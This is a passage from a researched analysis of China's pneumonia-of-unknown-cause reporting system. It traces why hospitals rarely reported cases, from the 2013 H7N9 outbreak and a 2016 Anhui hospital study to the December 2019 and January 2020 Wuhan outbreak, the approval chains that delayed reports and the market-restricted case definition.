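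On 31 March 2013 China reported the first human infections with H7N9 avian influenza to the World Health Organization. The health authorities then required laboratories to test every reported patient for H7N9 and several other viruses. Specimens now went directly to local or provincial CDC laboratories, bypassing the expert committees. Doctors who had no other explanation for a pneumonia could now report it without waiting for antibiotics to fail.

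Hospitals reported 1,118 cases between 30 March and 3 May, more than in the previous nine years. The daily number peaked at 61 on 8 April. Ninety-four of the patients had H7N9, about three-quarters of the 127 cases confirmed in the country by then. The 2019 paper adds that doctors could now report without a committee's approval, which suggests that the hospital committees' approval was no longer needed either. It also describes how the reports soon strained the laboratories and investigation teams, the authorities brought back the old procedure, and the number of reports fell.

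This is at best a poor natural experiment on the effect of gatekeepers, because too much changed at once. As the committees stopped acting as gatekeepers, the criteria also became looser, a useful test became available and the whole country heard about a deadly new virus. Any of these changes could have increased the number of reports.

Fear of a known disease probably explains more of the increase in reports than the simpler procedure does. The ten provinces and cities with H7N9 cases had 43% of China's population but reported 1,002 of the 1,118 pneumonia cases, about eleven times as many per head as the other 21. Over 90% of the patients they reported did not have H7N9, and hospitals everywhere must have had similar patients. If the simpler procedure applied nationwide, as it seems to have done, then removing the committees had little effect where doctors did not feel threatened.

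Some areas also screened cases informally before reporting them. In Jiangsu province, 20 of the 27 reported patients had H7N9, compared with 20 of 468 in Shanghai. Xiang and colleagues think that doctors in some provinces sent specimens to the local CDC first and reported only the patients who tested positive, as an earlier analysis had found for 2004–2007. This saves work during an outbreak if there is a test for the virus, but if there isn't, every specimen tests negative and no patients are reported.

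### Two hospitals in Anhui, 2016

Researchers from China CDC, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several local CDCs investigated why doctors did not report in ordinary times, which the 2013 figures cannot show. They looked for qualifying patients themselves, then asked the doctors about them. Their study ran from 29 February to 29 May 2016 in two hospitals in Anhui, a province in eastern China. The Second People's Hospital of Fuyang had 1,400 beds, specialised in infectious diseases and had treated one patient with H5N1 avian influenza and one with H7N9. Lu'an People's Hospital was a general hospital with 2,300 beds and no recent experience of avian influenza.

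A trained surveillance officer in each hospital checked new admissions every day, including weekends, for any of 56 diagnoses that suggested an acute respiratory infection. The officer compared each matching record with the four criteria. Because a patient might qualify only after several days of antibiotics, the officer checked the remaining patients twice more over the following days.

The officers screened 2,619 patients with respiratory infections, and 335 of them (13%) met the criteria. The proportion was almost the same in both hospitals. Half of the qualifying patients were on children's wards. The officers collected throat swabs from 311 patients. Eighteen had seasonal influenza and none had avian influenza.

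The hospitals did not enter any of the 335 in the national system. Even in the survey with the worst results, hospitals had missed less than a quarter of cases of diseases on the legal list.

The officers then held 307 interviews with the 81 doctors responsible for these patients, usually one for each patient. A doctor could give more than one reason for not reporting.

| Reason for not reporting | Fuyang (151 interviews) | Lu'an (156 interviews) |
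|---|---|---|
| Did not know of the reporting system | 50% | 100% |
| Did not understand the criteria | 4% | 100% |
| Judged that the patient did not meet the criteria | 45% | 0% |
| Wanted to treat the patient for longer first | 11% | 0% |
| Thought the procedure was complex | 1% | 0% |

None of the 37 doctors at Lu'an had heard of the system. At Fuyang, 24 doctors (55%) had, including everyone with more than ten years' experience but only 23% of those with less than five. This is probably because national training on the system had stopped after 2008, so younger doctors had never received it.

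No doctor cited pressure from officials or fear of punishment. They might not have admitted either to a colleague with a questionnaire, but ignorance of the system is enough to explain the result at Lu'an. A complaint about the procedure came up in only one interview, though doctors who had never heard of it could not have found it burdensome. The study therefore does not clear the committees of blame, but it suggests that abolishing them would have achieved little in a hospital where nobody knew the system existed.

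One case did go through most of the reporting steps. A doctor suspected a virus in a patient with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The patient was very ill, was not responding to treatment and had no diagnosis, so the doctor told a supervisor, who told the director. Experts on the ward, and then the hospital's expert committee, agreed that the patient met the criteria. The committee informed the hospital's disease control department, which reported the case to the local CDC and sent specimens. The tests were negative for influenza, and the hospital never entered the case in the network.

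Everyone on this route roughly followed the rules until the last step. Under the protocol, the hospital should have entered the case as soon as its committee failed to find a diagnosis, without waiting for the laboratory. Instead, the staff treated the negative result as a reason not to report. But a patient infected with a new virus would also have tested negative for the known ones.

In interviews, about 19% of patients said that they had recently been in close contact with someone who had similar symptoms, and 20% had been near poultry, pigs or other animals. Over 90% of the medical records had no entry on either question, so doctors would have missed many of the links that reveal a cluster. Yet 56% of the records had an entry on contact with water that might carry parasites, because Chinese medical records routinely include that question. The researchers proposed adding similar questions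 about contact with animals and sick people.

The study covered only two hospitals, at a time when the area had no human cases of avian influenza. But the same hospitals did little better in 2017, during the largest H7N9 epidemic so far. Fuyang sent the local CDC specimens from 35 possible cases, two of which tested positive for H7 influenza, but entered none of the 35 under the unknown-cause category. Lu'an sent no specimens, though it reported one confirmed H7N9 case directly to China CDC. Doctors at Fuyang clearly thought some patients were worth testing, but none of their suspicions appeared in the database that Beijing could see.

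### Too many reports or too few

Training doctors and enforcing the rules might not have been enough, because Xiang and colleagues argue that full compliance would have been unworkable. They estimate that if all of China's more than 20,000 hospitals reported every qualifying patient, they would file hundreds of thousands of reports a year.

This estimate is probably low, since it implies an average of only 10 to 50 patients per hospital per year. The six hospitals studied in 2008–2009 averaged about 74, and the two in Anhui saw about 168 each in only three months. These hospitals were probably larger than average, so multiplying their figures by 20,000 would probably overstate the total, but it could well exceed a million.

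Suppose 300,000 cases a year qualified for reporting, or about 820 a day. In spring 2013, China averaged 32 reported cases a day for five weeks, which strained the laboratories. Full reporting would have produced about 26 times as many every day of the year, and each case would have required a field investigation within 24 hours and a meeting of the county's experts.

That many reports could also have hidden a new disease. If the 300,000 were spread evenly over the population, a city of ten million people would have about 44 a week. Ten patients with a new virus would raise that to 54, which officials could easily mistake for a normal seasonal change. They would notice the ten only if the patients came from the same market, school or workplace and someone had recorded it.

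The criteria were deliberately broad. *Unknown Disease Outbreaks Detection* (Feng, Hu and Jiang, 2021) estimates that they would have covered 89% of patients with SARS, 82% of early COVID-19 patients and anywhere from 26% to 98% of patients with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is also caused by a coronavirus. These figures are rough and probably too high. For SARS, the researchers multiplied the percentages of patients with each feature, as if the features were independent, and they counted a temperature of 37.3 °C as a fever, although the ministry required 38 °C. Even so, the criteria would probably have covered most hospital patients with a disease resembling SARS, if doctors had applied them.

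A narrower definition would reduce the workload. The Anhui researchers suggested also requiring a relevant exposure, such as contact with animals or with someone similarly ill. In their sample, 43% of the patients interviewed had at least one such exposure. This rule would cut the 300,000 to about 130,000 reports a year, still eleven times the rate of spring 2013. If only contact with animals counted, about 60,000 would remain, five times that rate.

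A stricter rule depends more on knowing in advance where a new disease will come from. A rule based on animal contact may detect the first people infected by an animal, but it excludes everyone they infect. That would hide whether a new virus spreads between people, the most important fact about it. The criteria Wuhan adopted in January 2020 had the same problem.

Reporting only clusters would still require someone to notice that patients were connected. Vlieg and colleagues describe finding clusters as the real purpose of the Chinese system, which was never meant to detect every case. County CDCs were supposed to search each day's entries for patients with a place, date or occupation in common. But hospitals had entered almost nothing, so in practice someone on a ward had to notice the connection.

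China had not settled this trade-off by the end of 2019. The criteria were still so broad that following them would have overwhelmed the system, which coped because doctors ignored them. The Anhui results appeared in a medical journal on 3 September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan began to see the first COVID-19 patients. The problem persisted after the pandemic. In 2024 and 2025, Qi and colleagues interviewed 40 doctors, hospital managers and CDC staff in Chongqing and in Jingzhou, a city in Hubei. Most said they knew the rules, an improvement on Anhui, but 16 of the 17 doctors said they would not think first of pneumonia of unknown cause. The main complaints were still vague criteria, a complicated procedure and a lack of incentives.

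### What to expect of a Chinese city in 2019

This evidence suggests that if a new respiratory disease had appeared in any large Chinese city in 2019, the first few patients would have been scattered among hospitals, where doctors would have treated them for ordinary pneumonia and reported nothing, even if every official had been honest. The Anhui result, none reported out of 335, is statistically compatible with a true reporting rate of up to about 1%. At 1%, the chance that hospitals would enter at least one of the first 30 qualifying patients is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A single entry would have set off an automatic alert and appeared in the national database.

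That calculation treats each patient as a separate chance of a report, but doctors behave differently when they see several alarming patients together. The H5N1 record suggests that they would be much more likely to report an illness that reminded them of SARS or avian influenza. Experienced doctors and those at infectious disease hospitals would be the most likely to recognise the pattern. The first warning would therefore probably come from a doctor who noticed a cluster.

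But that clinician would probably tell a supervisor, and the hospital would call the local CDC and send specimens. The laboratory would test for influenza and find none. If the staff then did what staff in Anhui had done, they would enter nothing in the network. The city's disease control officials would know about the cluster before officials in Beijing, who would depend on them to pass the news on.

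## December 2019: how Beijing learned of the outbreak without the network

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases, and on 27 December one hospital reported it to its local CDC. The head of China CDC learned of the cases from the internet on 30 December. Until then, people had passed on the news through phone calls, visits and chat messages. The first entries in the direct reporting network date from 3 January 2020.

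| Date | Who had the news | Whom they told | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 December | Doctor at a small hospital near the Huanan market | Colleagues | In person |
| 27 December | Genomics company in Guangzhou | Doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital | Telephone |
| Late December | The same company | Research academy in Beijing; officials in Wuhan | Shared data; a visit |
| 27 December | Senior doctor at another hospital near the market | Her hospital, which told the district CDC | Report outside the network |
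| 30 December, afternoon | Head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital | Hospital offices; colleagues and a former classmate | Telephone; chat messages |
| 30 December, evening | Wuhan health commission | The city's hospitals | Two written notices, which leaked |
| 30 December, evening | Head of China CDC | Wuhan CDC, then the National Health Commission | Telephone call to Wuhan |
| 31 December | Wuhan health commission | The public | Website |

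### The first patients

The earliest case now in the network is a patient who fell ill on 8 December, according to WHO (2021), the report of a joint study by Chinese and international experts. The Chinese experts had reviewed and rejected three possible earlier cases, with onsets on 1, 2 and 7 December. One was a 62-year-old man who recovered from a minor illness after taking antibiotics and caught COVID-19 later in the month.

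Even 8 December may be too early. In a 2021 reconstruction of the first cases in the journal Science, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey argued that this patient had a dental problem on that date and developed COVID-19 only on 16 December. The earliest known case would then be a seafood seller at the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market who fell ill around 11 December.

There could also have been earlier cases that nobody recognised. Hospitals in Wuhan reviewed their records of 76,253 episodes of fever or respiratory illness from 1 October to 10 December. They picked out 92 that might have been COVID-19, and a panel of outside doctors rejected all of them. Blood from 67 of these patients contained no antibodies to the virus, but doctors took the samples more than a year later, when antibodies could have faded.

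Some of the first doctors to suspect something was wrong worked at Youfu Hospital, a mainly psychiatric hospital 200 metres from the market. *失去的机会，新冠疫情早期被忽视的小医院病例* (Wu and Wang, 2020), an article on early cases at small hospitals, describes three of Youfu's patients. On 12 December a 69-year-old stallholder came in with a dry cough but no fever. He was worried because seven or eight workers at the next stall had had high fevers for days. He refused a CT scan, so the doctor suggested a larger hospital with a fever clinic. The next morning the doctor told colleagues to wear masks and to give one to anyone who came from the market.

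The second patient, a 70-year-old man who bought stock at the market, arrived on 16 December after several days of fever. He thought 213 yuan was too much for a CT scan, so he paid 79 yuan for a chest X-ray, which showed nothing unusual. He later tested positive at another hospital. After seeing him, the doctors agreed not to diagnose such patients without a CT scan. When a third man came in on 27 December with a cough but no fever, they scanned him and found severe lung damage.

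None of the three patients clearly met the criteria for pneumonia of unknown cause when he first arrived. Two had no fever, and the third had a fever but a clear X-ray. The stallholder's remark about his neighbours was the most useful evidence, but they were not the hospital's patients, and a case card had no place to record them. The doctors sensibly sent each patient to a better-equipped hospital, but this also scattered the cases.

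A patient at Wuhan Central Hospital, a large public hospital a few kilometres from the market, was a stronger candidate for a report. He came to the emergency department on 16 December with a high fever that no medicine brought down. Ai Fen, the head of the department, described him in *发哨子的人* (Gong, 2020), an interview that censors removed within hours. On 22 December he moved to the respiratory ward, where doctors took fluid from his lungs for genetic sequencing. By then he probably met the criteria, if his blood count fitted. Entering him in the network would have sent an automatic text message to China CDC about eight days before its director heard of the outbreak. But the message would have been about only one patient, and the experts reviewing the case might have closed it after ruling out SARS and avian influenza.

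### The laboratory results

Hospitals had started sending samples to commercial laboratories because their own tests could not explain the illness. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) traces at least nine samples, all of which pointed to a virus resembling SARS.

The first result came from Vision Medicals, a genomics company in Guangzhou, which tested lung fluid taken on 24 December from a 65-year-old deliveryman at the market. He was probably the man Ai described, though the two accounts differ on when he entered the hospital. By 27 December the company had sequenced most of the virus. It telephoned Zhao Su, the hospital's head of respiratory medicine, instead of sending the usual written report, and told him it had found a new coronavirus. Executives then travelled to Wuhan to discuss the finding with hospital and disease control officials,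 who told them there were many similar patients.

Vision Medicals also gave its data to the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state-affiliated institution in Beijing. Mueller reports in *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked clues from Chinese scientists* that a team there submitted the sequence on 28 December to GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. GenBank's staff checked submissions for technical faults, not for danger to public health. They asked for corrections on 31 December, got no reply, and never published the submission, which the system deleted on 16 January. Anyone who read the submission in late December could have seen that a new coronavirus was a likely cause of the illness.

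BGI, one of China's largest genomics companies, received a sample on 26 December, finished sequencing it on 29 December, and found a new coronavirus about 80% similar to the SARS virus. Hospitals had sent BGI at least 30 pneumonia samples that month, and three contained the virus. A source at BGI told Caixin that the company had not known how many people were ill, since it handled many sequencing orders every day. BGI reported results to the Wuhan health commission by 1 January.

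The laboratories therefore identified the virus before the hospitals knew how many patients had it. Order 37 did not make commercial laboratories responsible for reporting, and they had no established way to enter a result in the network. They reported to the doctors who had paid for the test, and when a result alarmed them, they looked for someone in authority to call. Finding a new virus in one patient's lungs also did not prove that it had caused the pneumonia, and a researcher at a commercial laboratory later gave this as a reason for the slow announcement.

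### Zhang Jixian and the local disease control centers

On 26 December an elderly couple with fever and coughs came to see Zhang Jixian, head of respiratory medicine at a provincial hospital, often called Xinhua Hospital, near the market. Their CT scans did not look like ordinary viral pneumonia. Zhang had investigated suspected SARS patients in Wuhan in 2003, and Li, Cui and Zhang (2020), in *Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan*, attribute her alertness to this experience. She insisted on scanning the couple's son, who felt well, and found the same changes in his lungs. The next day she told the hospital about the family and a fourth patient, who came from the market. The hospital reported all four to the Jianghan district CDC.

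Hubei's authorities later said that her hospital made its report on 29 December. The hospital probably told the district first and the city and province two days later, which would make both dates right.

*Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* calculates that hospitals took 20 days to report the first COVID-19 case, compared with six days for the first case of H7N9 avian influenza in Shanghai in 2013. The 20-day figure is doubtful because it counts from 8 December and assumes that the first patient was already in Wuhan Central Hospital that day. If Worobey is right about the dental problem, counting from the seafood seller's illness gives about 16 days, still much slower than in Shanghai.

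Zhang did what the system relied on doctors to do, but her patients fitted the rules for pneumonia of unknown cause badly. The couple could not have gone three days on antibiotics at her hospital without improving before 29 December, and their son had no fever. The hospital could have reported an event instead, but that report would also have gone to the local CDC first.

Other hospitals soon called too, one with seven patients and two with three each. By 30 December the local CDCs had counted 25 cases, with onsets from 12 December, far more than the two linked patients needed for a cluster. These figures come from an internal report that later leaked, which Steven Lee Myers described in a New York Times investigation carried by the NZ Herald in March 2020. Liu (2021) writes in *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* that more than five unexplained cases in one area should have brought investigators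 from China CDC.

That same day a joint team from the city and provincial CDCs concluded that there were no clusters, although it had found a family with several infected members. Dali Yang reports this in *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19* (Good Authority, 2020). He thinks national experts would have recognised much sooner that the virus spread between people if they had seen the team's report.

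### The evening of 30 December

Shortly after four in the afternoon, a colleague showed Ai Fen a laboratory report that listed "SARS coronavirus". CapitalBio Medlab, a company in Beijing, had tested a sample from a 41-year-old man with no known connection to the market. The result was a false positive, which a sequencing expert later attributed to a limited database or a failure to retest. Ai thought the respiratory department should report the case because the patient was on its ward, but she phoned the hospital's public health and infection control offices herself to be safe.

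The mistake should have made reporting easier, because SARS, unlike a new disease, had its own code. If the hospital had entered the man as a suspected SARS patient within the two-hour limit, China CDC would have received a text message at once. Whatever else the two offices did after Ai's call, they did not enter his case that evening.

Ai also circled the words "SARS coronavirus" on the report in red and sent a photograph of it to a former classmate, a doctor at another Wuhan hospital who had asked about rumours from the market. She then posted the report in her department's chat group. By that night the photograph had spread among the city's doctors. Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at Ai's hospital, passed it to his medical school classmates and warned them that seven patients had SARS.

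Meanwhile the Wuhan health commission had sent hospitals two urgent notices. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), a bulletin from an international disease-alert service, contains a machine translation of press reports on both. The notice on treatment told hospitals not to turn patients away and to bring together specialists in respiratory, infectious and intensive care medicine. The other repeated the four official criteria for pneumonia of unknown cause and told hospitals to look for cases and report them to the commission. The commission was thus collecting cases through its own channel, and hospitals did not also enter them in the network as they should have.

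The first notice appeared on WeChat, China's main messaging service, 12 minutes after the commission issued it, according to *25 days that changed the world*, another New York Times investigation, which the Deccan Herald republished. Nobody has established who leaked the notices, though medical workers are the most likely source.

George Gao (Gao Fu) noticed them that evening while looking through chat groups. He was alarmed, Yang writes, that nobody had entered the cases in the national system. He telephoned the head of the Wuhan CDC, learned that the number of cases was well above the reporting threshold, and immediately alerted the leaders of the National Health Commission. Late that night the commission ordered a team of experts to leave for Wuhan in the morning. The experts arrived on 31 December and soon heard about the laboratory results.

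Part of this account comes from Hua Sheng, an economist who has defended China CDC, and it shows Gao in a good light. But when someone asked Gao how he had learned of the cases, he gave a less flattering answer: "Everyone saw it on the internet."

### The reprimands

At 10.20 that night Ai's hospital forwarded her an instruction from the city health commission not to release information about the pneumonia, with a warning that anyone whose leak caused panic would be held responsible. On 2 January the hospital's disciplinary officials accused her of spreading rumours. They told her to speak to each of her department's 200 or so staff individually, and only by word of mouth, and order them not to discuss the disease with anyone, even their spouses. The next day the police summoned Li and made him sign a promise to stop spreading what they called false statements. Li died of COVID-19 in February.

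These punishments cannot explain why the network was empty in December, because they came after Gao had already found out. Li, an ophthalmologist, was not treating the patients and had not made a formal report. But the punishments did affect what doctors did next. Ai, who had got into trouble despite following the internal procedure, stopped answering colleagues who asked her about the disease. She made her own staff wear masks, but doctors in departments such as ophthalmology and breast surgery got no such warning, and several fell seriously ill. At Youfu Hospital, however, news that police had disciplined medical workers helped convince one department head that something was wrong, and she began collecting cases.

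### How the public and the World Health Organization learned

On 31 December the Wuhan health commission published its first statement. It announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia, seven of them serious, and described the other patients as stable, with two expected to leave hospital soon. Officials at the National Health Commission later said they had ordered Wuhan to make the announcement.

The World Health Organization (WHO) also learned of the outbreak from the internet. Its China office noticed the statement on the Wuhan commission's website, translated it and sent it to the regional office, according to WHO (2020), the organisation's revised timeline. The same day, WHO's software for scanning public sources picked up the ProMED bulletin. ProMED's moderator had written that the rumours were very reminiscent of SARS, except that this time the local government was being transparent.

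In an earlier version of its timeline, published in April 2020, WHO wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cases, which many readers took to mean that China had notified WHO. WHO made clear in its revised timeline that the alert had come from its own office, as AFP reported in Dawn. Some press accounts still say that the Chinese government informed WHO on 31 December. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) distinguishes between notifying WHO of an outbreak and verifying one that WHO has asked about, and the revised timeline fits verification. WHO asked China for information on 1 January, asked again on 2 January and received an answer on 3 January.

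### Three accounts of who told Beijing

Hubei's authorities maintain that the system worked. They say the Wuhan and Hubei CDCs identified the unusual cases and forwarded the information to China CDC in good time at the end of December. On 4 February 2020 the province gave Zhang Jixian a merit award for prompting her hospital's report.

China CDC gives a different account. Feng Zijian, its deputy director, said the direct reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously", and the center wrote in its announcements that it "learned of" the outbreak, not that Wuhan notified it. One of its leaders blamed the number of levels in the reporting chain. Liu objects that a direct system should have had no such levels, but this is true only of single cases, not of outbreaks reported as events.

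Yang's reconstruction is closest to China CDC's, but he gives more weight to local officials' choices. He told the New York Times that the local health administration had decided not to use the network and was trying to deal with the problem within the province. In his 2026 paper, Yang adds that the authorities in Wuhan and Hubei responded actively. At a meeting in Wuhan on New Year's Eve, officials considered clinical, epidemiological and genetic evidence and decided to close the market and begin an emergency programme.

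Hubei's account is the hardest to believe. It mentions no message to China CDC before Gao's telephone call, and cases did not appear in the network until four days after the call. Local officials may well have answered Gao's questions that evening, or sent documents the next day, and later described this as timely reporting. Zhang's award shows only that her hospital told the authorities in Wuhan and Hubei.

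Some people in Beijing had important evidence before 30 December, which also weakens China CDC's version. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences had the sequence by 28 December. Global Voices' *China censors report of how authorities hid COVID-19 genome sequence test result* states that Vision Medicals also shared its result with China CDC on 27 December. That claim comes from a summary of a Caixin article that censors removed, and Caixin's English version mentions only the academy. If the claim is correct, someone at China CDC knew about the virus three days before its director heard about the patients.

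The delay that a working network could have prevented in December was fairly short. About three days passed between Zhang's report to the district and Gao's call, and perhaps eight between the Central Hospital patient's transfer and the call. During SARS, by comparison, Guangdong's outbreak had been under way for about two months when a ministry team arrived.

### How many cases there were

Later studies found many more cases with onset in December than the 27 that Wuhan announced.

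| Count | Cases | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Local CDCs, 30 December 2019 | 25 | Patients whom hospitals had brought to their attention |
| Wuhan health commission, 31 December 2019 | 27 | Announced cases |
| China CDC study, February 2020 | 104 | Confirmed cases with onset by 31 December |
| WHO joint study, 2021 | 174 | 100 laboratory-confirmed and 74 clinically diagnosed cases with onset in December |

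Sixth Tone's *105 People Were Infected With COVID-19 by Dec. 31, Study Says* gives the China CDC figure as 105, one more than Yang does. The joint study's number of confirmed cases is almost the same as China CDC's, so the rise to 174 comes mainly from including patients whom doctors diagnosed without a laboratory test.

Wuhan seems to have published roughly the number of cases it had on 31 December, since the announced figure was close to the local CDCs' own count, but it did not say how incomplete that number was likely to be. The later studies do not show that the city concealed 77 or 147 known patients. They count people by the day they fell ill, and many of those people would not yet have seen a doctor, let alone been diagnosed. Likewise, the 15 deaths in the China CDC study are deaths among people who fell ill in December, some of whom died weeks later.

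Even 174 is only a fraction of the infections. The Los Angeles Times' *Fresh look at earliest COVID cases points to live-animal market* (2021), reporting on Worobey's study, notes that at most 7% of infected people end up in hospital and that severe illness takes nearly two weeks to develop. If the 27 announced patients were 7% of those infected, there had been about 390 infections, most of them around the middle of the month. The number by 31 December must have been higher because the virus had kept spreading.

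Worobey examined whether doctors had found so many patients from the market only because they were looking there. He traced how three hospitals identified their first patients and concluded that the doctors had relied on symptoms and CT scans, whether or not a patient had been to the market, as the Pulitzer Center reports. Ten of the 19 earliest cases had a link to the market, as did about a third of the patients in the joint study whose history was known. The market's role in the origin of the virus remains in dispute, and Weissman (2026) cites early Chinese papers in which the first patients had no connection to it. For disease reporting, it matters more that nearly half of the first patients whom doctors recognised, nine of Worobey's 19, had no known link to the market. Hospitals therefore already had evidence by the end of December that looking only for people who had been there would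 miss many cases.

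## January 2020: how approvals and a narrow case definition kept cases out

The first COVID-19 patients appeared in the direct reporting network on 3 January 2020, four days after the head of China CDC learned of the outbreak online. This was too late for an early warning, but Beijing could still have used the network to see how fast the outbreak was growing. In *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of Associated Press investigations, Kang (2021) reports that China CDC's internal bulletins recorded no new cases from 5 to 17 January, while hundreds of patients were arriving in hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere.

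Officials required hospitals to get approval before reporting a patient. The city also adopted a case definition (the written criteria for who counts as a case) that excluded anyone without a link to the Huanan market or to a patient already counted. The official total depended on laboratory tests that Wuhan could not complete on its own.

### Permission to report

Around 3 January, experts from the National Health Commission and Hubei drew up a handbook on the new pneumonia. It kept the 2007 national procedure for pneumonia of unknown cause, under which only the hospital's own experts had to review a case before it entered the database. Human Rights in China's *Chronicle of the Wuhan New Coronavirus Epidemic*, a day-by-day compilation of press reports and official notices, quotes the passage.

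On 3 January, however, an official at a district CDC told the doctor who handled reports at Wuhan Central Hospital that this was "a special contagious disease", to be reported only after superiors had notified the hospital. The New York Times investigation in the NZ Herald cites an internal hospital report that leaked in early 2020 for this account. According to Caixin's *Wuhan Doctors Say Colleagues Died in Vain Amid Official Cover-Up* (2020), several doctors confirmed the document was genuine, and the hospital declined to comment. The hospital had a motive to blame officials, since its managers had reprimanded Ai Fen and told staff not to discuss the disease. But the report gives dates and names, and doctors elsewhere in the city describe similar obstacles.

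Officials added further conditions over the next ten days:

| Date | Who gave the instruction | What the hospital needed before reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | District CDC | Notice from superiors |
| 5 January | District authorities | A second expert consultation, held by the district |
| 12 January | Provincial health commission official | Confirmation by the city and the province |
| 13 January | City health commission official | Tests at district, city and provincial level, then the provincial health commission's consent |

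The evidence for 5 January is the weakest, because Human Rights in China takes it from a blogger's interview with a member of the hospital's staff.

Under the final version, the hospital first had to complete its own tests and convene its own experts. If they found no cause, it asked the district health commission for another consultation and the district CDC for sampling. Laboratories at district, city and provincial level then tested the samples in turn. The hospital could enter the patient in the reporting network only if all the laboratories failed to find a cause and the provincial commission agreed. The 2004 reform had let hospitals report cases without going through these levels, but Wuhan now required their review before a hospital could report.

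The rule also made little sense by the time officials announced it. China had identified the new coronavirus several days earlier, so a patient who tested positive no longer had pneumonia of unknown cause. The network had no separate entry for the new disease until 24 January, so the rule, read literally, allowed hospitals to enter only those COVID-19 patients whose tests had missed the virus. Officials probably didn't intend this, and seem to have expected confirmed cases to be reported up through the health commissions instead.

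Hospitals did file some reports before the rules tightened. Human Rights in China records that Central Hospital filed nine cards for pneumonia of unknown cause on 8 January, four on 9 January and one on 10 January. By 13 January, Union Hospital had filed 11 and Xinhua Hospital nine. On the morning of 13 January, the head of infectious disease control at the Jianghan district CDC telephoned Central Hospital and asked it to change its 10 January report to other illnesses. Wuhan's hospitals then filed no more cards until 24 January.

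It is unclear what happened to these 34 cards. If the hospitals entered them in the network, China CDC should have received automatic text messages. Its bulletins showed no new cases, but this does not prove that the database had none. The district CDC may have held the cards back, or the bulletins may have counted only confirmed cases and ignored those of unknown cause. Kang leaves open whether local officials failed to report the cases or national officials failed to record them.

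One patient at Central Hospital shows how the approvals worked in practice. On 11 January, the hospital's experts could not rule out pneumonia of unknown cause, so the hospital informed the district health commission. The commission told it to arrange sampling with the district CDC, but the head of the district CDC replied that the center had to wait for notice from the commission. When the hospital asked the commission again on 13 January, it was told to wait. Staff from the city CDC came to collect samples on 16 January, by which time the hospital had 48 suspected cases.

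A doctor at the hospital told Caixin that for a disease such as hepatitis B, the reporting form popped up on the screen as soon as a doctor entered the diagnosis, and the doctor only had to complete it and click OK. But this required a diagnosis, and officials were withholding one for the new pneumonia. Hospitals also avoided words that might have led to a report. After a nurse in Ai's department fell ill, participants in an emergency meeting on 11 January had the wording of her scan report changed from possible viral pneumonia to "scattered infection" in both lungs.

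The delays also affected patients and staff. Central Hospital could not transfer undiagnosed patients to Jinyintan, the city's infectious disease hospital, so they accumulated on ordinary wards. More than 230 of Central Hospital's 4,000 staff caught COVID-19, the highest rate of any hospital in Wuhan. Human Rights in China thinks the blocked reports contributed to this, though the hospital's location near the market and its ban on masks in most departments must have mattered too.

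Not every doctor tried to report. Wei Peng, a fever clinic doctor at a community hospital, had never heard of the warning system and would not have bothered to use it. "There is no gain for you if you report," he told the South China Morning Post (*Why did China's multimillion-dollar early warning system fail?*, 2020).

### The green and white handbooks

Wuhan had two versions of the handbook, one with a white cover and one with a green cover. China Youth Daily's *白皮手册与绿皮手册* (2020) found one difference in their tables of contents. The white version had an extra document, headed "inclusion and exclusion criteria", which set out which patients hospitals should report.

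The green handbook used the same four signs as the 2007 national rule but set no minimum temperature. A patient with all four signs and no other diagnosis counted as a case. A patient who had been exposed to the market, or to someone similarly ill, could count without a three-day wait to see whether antibiotics failed.

The white handbook's criteria required all four signs, with a fever of at least 38 °C. The patient also had to meet one of these conditions:

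1. long-term work at the Huanan market since 1 December 2019;
2. more than three hours spent processing, selling, slaughtering, handling or moving goods there in the two weeks before falling ill;
3. clear contact with poultry or wild animals there in the same two weeks, by touching them or watching from within a metre;
4. living, studying or sharing a ward with a patient who met the definition, or caring for one without effective protection.

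A customer who had spent ten minutes at the market buying fish would not have qualified.

The four patients in this table are invented. All have pneumonia on a scan, a low lymphocyte count and no other diagnosis.

| Patient | Temperature and treatment | Exposure | Green handbook | White handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stallholder | 38.6 °C, no better after three days of antibiotics | Works at the market | Counted | Counted |
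| Retired teacher | 39 °C, no better after three days of antibiotics | None known | Counted | Not counted |
| Nurse | 38.5 °C, no better after three days of antibiotics | Treated the teacher without protection | Counted | Not counted |
| Taxi driver | 38.4 °C, arrived today, no antibiotics yet | None known | Not counted yet | Not counted |

The nurse's case is the most important of the four. She probably caught the disease from a patient, but the white handbook excluded her because it had excluded the teacher. The handbook allowed for spread between people only along a chain of patients who each met the definition. If one person in the chain had a mild illness, everyone infected further along it went uncounted unless they had their own link to the market. Cases counted this way would have seemed to come mostly from the market, whether or not the virus was spreading freely elsewhere.

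Sources disagree about who wrote the white criteria. A member of the first national expert team told China Youth Daily that the team drafted the green definition with Hubei's experts, that Wuhan later added the white criteria, and that the National Health Commission did not know about them at first. Wu and Wang, whose article draws on doctors at Youfu Hospital, attribute a similar market requirement to the national experts. The expert had an obvious interest in denying responsibility, but the doctors had received the criteria from above and may have assumed that the visitors wrote them. The existence of two handbooks favours the expert's account. So does the fact that a member of the second national team remembered revising a green handbook, which three Wuhan doctors had never seen. The Wuhan health commission did not answer the newspaper's questions.

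The national experts nevertheless worked from a similarly selected group of patients. Feng Zijian of China CDC later said that 26 of the first 27 cases they received had been exposed to the market. A study of the 41 patients identified by 2 January found that 14 had not been exposed. Human Rights in China suspects that officials deliberately gave the experts the market cases, but notes that the city was already refusing to arrange transfers to Jinyintan for Central Hospital patients who had no connection to the market. Experts who examined patients at Jinyintan would therefore have seen mostly market cases even if nobody had tried to deceive them.

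Hospitals learned of the white criteria at meetings and a training session on about 3 and 4 January. One emergency department head said managers let staff pass them on only in person, by telephone or by voice message. Not all hospitals followed the criteria, and Union Hospital seems to have used something close to the green definition.

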